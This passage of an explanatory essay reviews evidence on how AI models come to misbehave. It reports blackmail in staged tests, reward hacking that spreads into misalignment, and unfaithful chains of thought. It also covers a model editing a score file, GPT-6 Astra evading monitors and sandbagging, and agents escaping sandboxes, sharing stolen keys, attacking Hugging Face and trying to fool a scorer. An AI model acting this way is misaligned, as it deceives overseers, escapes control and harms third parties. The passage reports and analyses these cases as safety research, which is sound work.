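Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's public explanation that it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. The experiments don't establish this, because showing that good stories improved the model's behaviour doesn't prove that bad stories had made it worse. To test that, Anthropic would have had to remove the bad stories and train the model again, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale.

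The evidence against the other explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehaviour kept falling during RL, and took this as a sign that RL was not the source. But they ran that RL in environments designed to make the model harmless, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of RL on maths and coding. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that researchers at Palisade suggested RL on maths and coding as a partial cause of self-preserving behaviour.

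A University of California study found that models sometimes act to preserve other models. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models could be reproducing people's instinct to protect those they care about, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a decent human norm could lead a model to obstruct its operators.

### How much post-training suppresses

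Whatever caused the blackmail, later training largely eliminated it in Anthropic's tests. Kutasov and colleagues report a blackmail rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The content of the training examples mattered more than their similarity to the test. Across three staged dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

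A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked about as well. None of the dilemmas were the AI's own, so the model had to extend the principles in that advice to its own actions. This is the best evidence that human norms in a model's training can improve safety as much as human vices can harm it. Earlier training had already covered what blackmail is and why people condemn it, and a modest amount of further training made the model act accordingly.

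A low score can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anybody. But it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The training had suppressed the behavior the tests measured, which made the remaining problem harder to detect.

### Misalignment that starts with a reward

RL can also produce misalignment without any bad examples. A model that finds a way to earn reward without doing the job properly will tend to repeat it, as the CoastRunners boat did. In a language model, this habit may lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarises a November 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking in production environments led to misalignment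 on safety tests and realistic agent tasks. The researchers did not train the model on descriptions of malicious behaviour to produce this result.

OpenAI's result was milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of malice. The toxic persona feature still became more active. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so it is hard to say why one found broader misalignment.

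These studies are evidence against blaming pretraining text alone, because RL triggered the misbehaviour. But the text may explain why the misbehaviour spread. People who write about cheats usually give them other faults, so a model that learns to cheat could come to resemble that kind of character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misalignment spreads less with "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt explicitly asks for or permits the bad behaviour. This supports the explanation, because cheating with permission is much weaker evidence of bad character. The CoastRunners agent, which was not trained on human writing, showed no sign of learning anything worse than driving its boat in circles.

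Eshuijs and colleagues' own experiments show how much a model's behavior depends on the situation. They trained 11 open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users, half of whom preferred advice that would harm them later. One of these users was an aspiring fashion model who wanted to take up smoking to stay thin. After training, a Llama model praised the idea and encouraged her to start, but it advised a cautious new parent to find other ways to manage stress.

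Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a therapist (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when playing a general assistant (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). In the therapy setting, a model could earn a high reward without giving harmful advice, and the larger ones usually did. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would turn harmful, so a developer can't assume that a model that scores well on them will stay safe during RL.

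The type of training also affects how much a model's existing behavior protects it. In the RL that Eshuijs and colleagues used, a model learns only from answers it has written itself, so training can't reinforce harmful advice it never gives. Fine-tuning on examples the model didn't write lacks this protection. Wang and colleagues similarly found that earlier safety training reduced emergent misalignment under RL but not under ordinary fine-tuning.

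RL of this kind therefore starts from behaviour that pretraining and earlier post-training have made available, so it is hard to tell whether the text or the reward is to blame. An experiment could separate them by giving the same exploitable rewards to models pretrained on different text, such as the four that Tice and colleagues built. If cheating spread equally far in all of them, stories about AI would be an unlikely cause, though the models would still have been trained on plenty of text about dishonest people.

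## Studies of the gap between fluent speech and internal computation

A model that has learned to write like a person, or to take on a human persona, may still reach its answers in a way that no person would. People judge others by how they talk. Someone who can explain a medical diagnosis can usually add up a bill, and someone who describes how they solved a problem usually did something of the kind. If people expect the same of language models, they may misjudge where a model will fail, and they may believe an account of its reasoning that doesn't match what the network computed. The second mistake matters more for misalignment because much AI oversight consists of reading what models write.

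### How people generalise from a model's answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people infer about a model from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, BERT, a small and fairly old language model, could learn to predict the changes from the text of the questions. The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs.

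They use an example to explain why a more capable model can mislead people more. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with a single-variable one, and may end up with more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

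To test real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each combination of belief and outcome as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's estimate of the chance that it will. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means a threshold of 99%. The researchers then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99% threshold the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

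This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. With α at 99, the score is close to people's average doubt that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people gave Alpaca roughly a 61% chance of success on the questions it failed, and GPT-4 roughly 62%. People were overconfident about both models. The comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference could be chance. The rescaling also removes GPT-4's advantage of having fewer wrong answers for people to be overconfident about.

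Individual failures are more convincing evidence of the gap. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one. Newer models would probably get these right, but their surprising failures then occur on harder tasks, where users are less able to spot them.

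The participants saw answers to test questions and didn't talk with a model, so the study doesn't show that fluent speech caused their overconfidence. Much of that overconfidence probably comes from the model's generality, because users have to guess which of many tasks a general system can do, whereas they know what a protein-design tool is for.

### Tracing an addition

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the calculation inside the network and found that the model used a different method.

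They built a more readable substitute for the model by replacing many of its internal units with 30 million features that often respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer and found two parallel paths. One path handled rough sizes, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other handled only final digits, with a 6 and a 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

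The final-digit feature is also active when the model predicts the publication year in certain journal citations. For example, volume 36 of an annual journal founded in 1960 came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, another sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Its training did not require the explanation to match the method. Text training is therefore directly responsible for the false explanation, though not for the unfamiliar method.

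A model's wrong explanation of how it added two numbers is harmless if the sum is correct, and people can't fully describe their own mental arithmetic either. Two other cases are more troubling. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described a calculation that researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to write steps that would lead to that answer. However, when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones.

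These are selected examples, so they show that models sometimes give false accounts of their own computation, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Chains of thought and planted hints

The model explained its addition after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have affected the result. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes input for the text that follows, so it can be part of the calculation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what determined the answer.

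Anthropic tested faithfulness in 2025 by planting hints. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the hint changed the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

(changed answers where the chain of thought mentions the hint) / (all changed answers)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful. RL that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness a little at first and then stopped helping. When RL taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

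Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the rate at which the model mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. All of these models learned from text, so the wide range suggests that developers can do a good deal to improve faithfulness.

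The exact percentages are uncertain because they can depend on how answers are classified. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models recognising the influence and suppressing it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

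Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the same problem in standard test questions without hints. One sign of the problem is when a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

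A chain of thought can be useful for safety even if it is incomplete, as long as it contains enough for a reader to notice misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model could therefore mention hints rarely on average but often in the cases that a monitor most needs to catch. However, the experiment covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, and the under-2% result for helpful hints, which the model exploited, is evidence against monitorability.

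### Traits that pass through numbers

Developers also read or filter training text, and other models write a growing share of it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from model-written data that has no visible connection to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything else, and a "student" model that has never seen the instruction trains on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though a person checking its training data would have seen nothing about animals.

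If the same thing happened with a harmful goal, reading the data would be little protection. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile, however. They trained their students with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here B and A are small matrices, the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. The trait appeared most strongly at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

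The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. It was then trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves. At the most effective rank for this set-up, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had no system prompt.

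These results make subliminal learning a less likely route for serious misalignment, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish. The effect's dependence on the system prompt may also give little protection, because a company might use the same standard prompt in training and in its product. When Nief and colleagues used a prompt calling the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate for wolves reached 97.9%.

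This effect probably has little to do with human writing, since the student learned from digits. It might also occur when other kinds of neural networks learn by copying one another.

### Internal representations linked to words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published evidence that some of a model's silent reasoning is closer to language than the addition study would suggest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a technique called the Jacobian lens, which looks for internal patterns that make a model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

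J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the network's activity at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the former would alter the latter. Averaging over a thousand prompts leaves the effects that hold across many contexts. The researchers multiply the activity at a layer by J_ℓ and convert the result into scores for words, as the model does at its last layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write. They call the patterns behind these words the J-space.

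Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The patterns must therefore help produce the answers.

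This is good evidence that a language model's words are related to its reasoning. It also suggests an advantage of training on text, because the J-space was already present after pretraining. This lens would not work on a network that had never learned any words.

The same study contains the clearest evidence that fluent speech is a poor guide to how well a model reasons. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Someone chatting with the damaged model might not notice a problem until they gave it a task with several steps.

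A smaller intervention had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

The lens has already revealed information that auditors would want. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatens anybody in the staged blackmail scenario. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Suppressing them might have disturbed other processes too, but most likely the good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to work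 on, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

The lens only approximates what the network does. It identifies concepts that correspond to single tokens, although extensions can cover some longer phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, it produces mostly noise. It could also miss a plan that the network represented in some other form. The near-total loss of multi-step reasoning suggests that not much of that reasoning happens in forms the lens misses, at least in the tasks tested.

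### Reading chains of thought in practice

Chains of thought have been useful to developers despite their omissions. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that monitoring them has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Difficult reasoning tends to appear in words because of how language models are built. An ordinary language model with L layers can do only about L steps of computation in sequence before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This makes long reasoning harder to keep entirely inside the network, but the text can still be dishonest or unclear.

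That protection may be weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

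Those results come mainly from evaluations in which testers told the model to evade its monitors, so they measure ability more than inclination. OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's lower monitorability makes that comparison harder to interpret. To the extent that flags depend on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading chains of thought.

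Changes in architecture could make models' reasoning even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send the network's activity through the same layers repeatedly. A model that goes through L layers R times can do about R × L steps before it writes anything. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They expected other companies to take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Readable reasoning is therefore a feature of some current designs, and training on human text doesn't guarantee that future models will have it.

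### AlphaZero's visible strangeness

AlphaZero learned chess without human games or explanations, so it has no human account of its play to imitate. Its unfamiliar reasoning is visible in its moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) discusses a position in which most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to a quiet square, as part of a plan to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

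Schut and colleagues looked for the ideas behind such moves by searching the network's activity for directions that corresponded to a plan. They kept only directions that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn to use. They then turned these into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, who became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier results, so practice might explain some of the improvement. Earlier research had found many human concepts inside AlphaZero, so only part of its knowledge is alien to humans.

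AlphaZero's search record is a more reliable account of its deliberation than a chain of thought is of a language model's. The record lists the continuations the search examined, in ordinary chess notation, and it can't leave out the search behind the decision because the program uses that search to choose its move. The network's evaluation of each position remains opaque. A language model can achieve something similar by translating a question into a program for ordinary software to run, though Young notes that this works only for questions people can express as code.

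Visible strangeness also offers limited protection, since even the commentators misjudged AlphaGo's 37th move. People can overestimate a game-playing system too. Schut and colleagues cite evidence that small adversarial changes can mislead AlphaZero, which few spectators would expect of a program that plays better than any human. In chess, at least, the result of the game eventually shows whether a strange move was good. An RL agent doing office work without any training on human text would give its supervisors no false explanations, but they would have to judge its strange actions by their consequences.

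## Field evidence on how fast models spread and become agents

People can judge an agent by the consequences of its actions only if they know it is running and can stop it in time. Detecting and stopping agents both become harder as agents multiply. Anyone with access to a capable language model can turn it into an agent with little work, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months.

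### One cycle of an agent

An agent needs a goal, observations, actions and memory. For a language model all four can be text, so the scaffold can be a short loop that joins pieces of text together. If M is the model and hₜ is everything in its input at step t, then

aₜ = M(hₜ), oₜ = run(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

where aₜ is the command the model writes, oₜ is the text that comes back when ordinary software runs the command, and + means putting one text after another. Only M needs training.

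Suppose a user asks an agent why last night's backup failed. The scaffold places the request after its standing instructions, a list of tools and any notes from earlier sessions. The model writes a command to read the backup log. The scaffold recognises the command by its format, opens the file and adds the last lines of the log to the input. On the next call, the model finds an error about a full disk and asks for a list of the largest files. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without a command. Lazar (2024) explains in *Frontier AI Ethics* that a language model has no memory beyond its input, so the scaffold has to save anything worth keeping and load it again later.

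Giving this agent a new tool can be as simple as adding a paragraph that describes the tool. A Go program's network takes a board position and returns a move, so teaching it to read backup logs would require new inputs and outputs, a simulator and more training.

AutoGPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, ran a loop like this around OpenAI's models. The Center for AI Safety's *ChaosGPT and the rise of language model agents* describes ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody soon built with AutoGPT and gave the goal of destroying humanity. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but did no real damage. The episode is better evidence about people than about models, because someone gave a free agent this goal almost as soon as one was available.

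A year later, Lazar still considered AutoGPT a proof of concept and thought models planned too poorly to work unsupervised when the stakes were high. Agents today use the same basic loop, so much of the improvement since then must have come from the models. RL on long sequences of tool calls is a likely reason.

The best-known open-source agent of 2026 is OpenClaw. According to *The Lobster in the Machine*, an article from the United Nations University, it runs continuously in the background and wakes at regular intervals. It can read the user's files, browse the web, send emails and run commands while its owner sleeps. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that its first code appeared on 25 November 2025. By 15 February, 600 people had contributed to it and it had 196,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A documentation page, *OpenClaw*, lists 373,000 stars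 in May.

Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. This interest soon attracted businesses. The owner of AI.com advertised a version that needed no technical skill, though Willison thought it looked like vaporware because customers could only reserve a name.

OpenClaw stores its memory and skills as plain text files on the user's machine. This partly fulfils Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that people could read an agent's plans. But an agent that works overnight can act long before anyone opens the files, and one that reads strangers' emails is exposed to prompt injection.

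### How far open-weight models lag

An agent's abilities depend mostly on the model inside it, so the spread of dangerous agents depends on how soon strong models become free to download. Epoch AI measured this from January to May 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

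That test favors open models. It recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Even six months may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly.

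In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag in hacking. The strongest was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview had completed, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

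Lyptus Research compared models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that uses a separate hacking index, and the two results are fairly close.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
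|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, generous test | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, stricter test | 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure for the lag in hacking has fallen from the 6–10 months it found through most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the overall lag has risen slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

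A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so AISI's lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November. But AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2, but in a joint British and American test it was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

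Open models can be useful without matching the leading models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, however, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

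The lag gives defenders time to prepare. They need that time because, as AISI notes, anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Filtering the training data does offer some lasting protection.

### Falling prices and copying

Open models can also do the same work for much less money. AISI used advertised prices to compare costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated corporate network.

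Harder tasks are also becoming affordable. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before.

A developer can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many prompts and training its own model to predict the answers. The training can use the same next-token loss as pretraining, with the answers as the text. A company that sells access to a language model therefore gives every customer potential training data. It can forbid competitors to train on the answers, block suspicious accounts and hide the chain of thought, but it still has to show customers the answers.

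A copy made this way best learns the skills shown in the answers it trains on. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, its answers will contain few examples of them, which might leave the copy weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. Less training on hacking could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the test scores how much Moonshot copied.

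Developers have also quickly reproduced AI systems that don't generate text. DeepMind described AlphaZero in December 2017, and in May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that used much the same method and beat professional Go players. Volunteers began building a chess version, Leela Chess Zero, the same year with donated computer time. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and people could download a rival, Stable Diffusion, that August.

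Language models were not clearly faster to reproduce than AlphaZero. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind published AlphaZero's method while OpenAI kept most details of GPT-4 secret. Still, text training does not seem to make models unusually quick to reproduce. But unlike a Go program, which can only play Go, a reproduced language model can be put straight into an agent loop.

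### Espionage and other deliberate attacks

In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude for espionage. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the campaign as the first documented case of large-scale espionage run mostly by AI. The attackers used Claude to split complex attacks into steps and automated 80–90% of the operations.

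If human labour had been the only limit, cutting the human share of the work to between 10% and 20% would have let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper estimate, because the work left to people may well have been the hardest part.

The campaign was misuse, since people supplied the harmful goal. It is good evidence that agents can do much of the work of an attack. It reveals little about text training in particular, because the attackers benefited from Claude's coding skill, which pretraining and RL both helped to produce. Spies could do as much with an equally skilled system trained another way, although being able to direct Claude in ordinary language was probably convenient.

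The attackers used a model that Anthropic hosted, so the campaign did not depend on open weights either. Anthropic's access controls did not keep them out, but hosting the model meant Anthropic could notice the activity. No developer can do that when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* (2026) recounts a later, broader campaign found by the security firm GreyNoise, in which an AI-run attack on PaperCut, a program for managing printers, compromised at least 440 installations belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker controlled the whole network seven minutes after getting in. The attack never got that far at most of the victims GreyNoise identified, and an ordinary web firewall stopped one attempt completely.

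### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hard hacking tasks. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the incident. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but could install software through an internal package service.

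During training in May, an agent had left a note on that service asking others for a missing file. Agents later used the service as a message board and found a way to make it send internet requests for them. OpenAI rebuilt the service after it crashed in early July, which erased the board, but by 8 July the agents had made another. Two days later, one of them found Hugging Face users' passwords and access keys exposed online and shared them. Agents then broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

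Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the inquiry they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in a separate post. About 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to OpenAI, the agents had read that the scorer checked how they found an answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

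OpenAI's analysis points to several causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest did most of the damage. During one of the research model's RL runs, the model increasingly tried to probe the surrounding computer systems, and training reinforced these attempts. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training that had taught agents to work together.

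Among all the incidents, these trends within a training run are the best evidence that RL contributed to the behaviour. But OpenAI measured them afterwards, using monitors it had tuned to find this kind of behaviour, and it says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". It compares the agents to the CoastRunners boat, which had no human text to learn from.

Human text probably contributed as well. The agents knew a great deal about software, left each other written requests and divided up the work. They also took on goals from one another's messages. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and then another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

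The harm required poor containment, because the agents could have tried the same cheats without reaching another company if the package service had been properly isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs of trouble. One team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling the July crash did not realise how important this was.

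We therefore can't tell from the breach how much of the behaviour came from text, RL or the set-up, because all three were present throughout. Measuring the effect of that RL would require running the same base model with and without it in the same sandbox. The breach does count against LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people asked. In its chain of thought, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against reaching its goal. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

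### Incidents in late 2026

Similar cases have since come from outside the large laboratories. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a breach of the American company WorkOS that began on 25 October. A lone security researcher was testing ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, when it reportedly left its test environment. It found an old internal application that WorkOS had left open to the internet, logged in with an easily guessed identifier, and downloaded customers' contact details and some of their correspondence.

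WorkOS noticed five days later, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of the system. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident and reported deleting the data. WorkOS and an outside investigator confirmed that the tool was responsible, but nobody has explained publicly how it got out. As Origo notes, the case doesn't prove the tool had developed goals of its own.

On 15 October, India's computer emergency response team warned that agents run by unnamed AI developers had gone beyond their research tasks and read real organisations' records. According to Eurasia Review, none of those organisations had detected the intrusion, and they learned of it only from the developers. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (2026), Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, says the risk rises sharply when somebody gives an agent a long, difficult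 task and leaves it unsupervised. This fits OpenAI's finding about unsolved tasks, and people are likely to use cheap background agents this way.

### What wide access gives defenders

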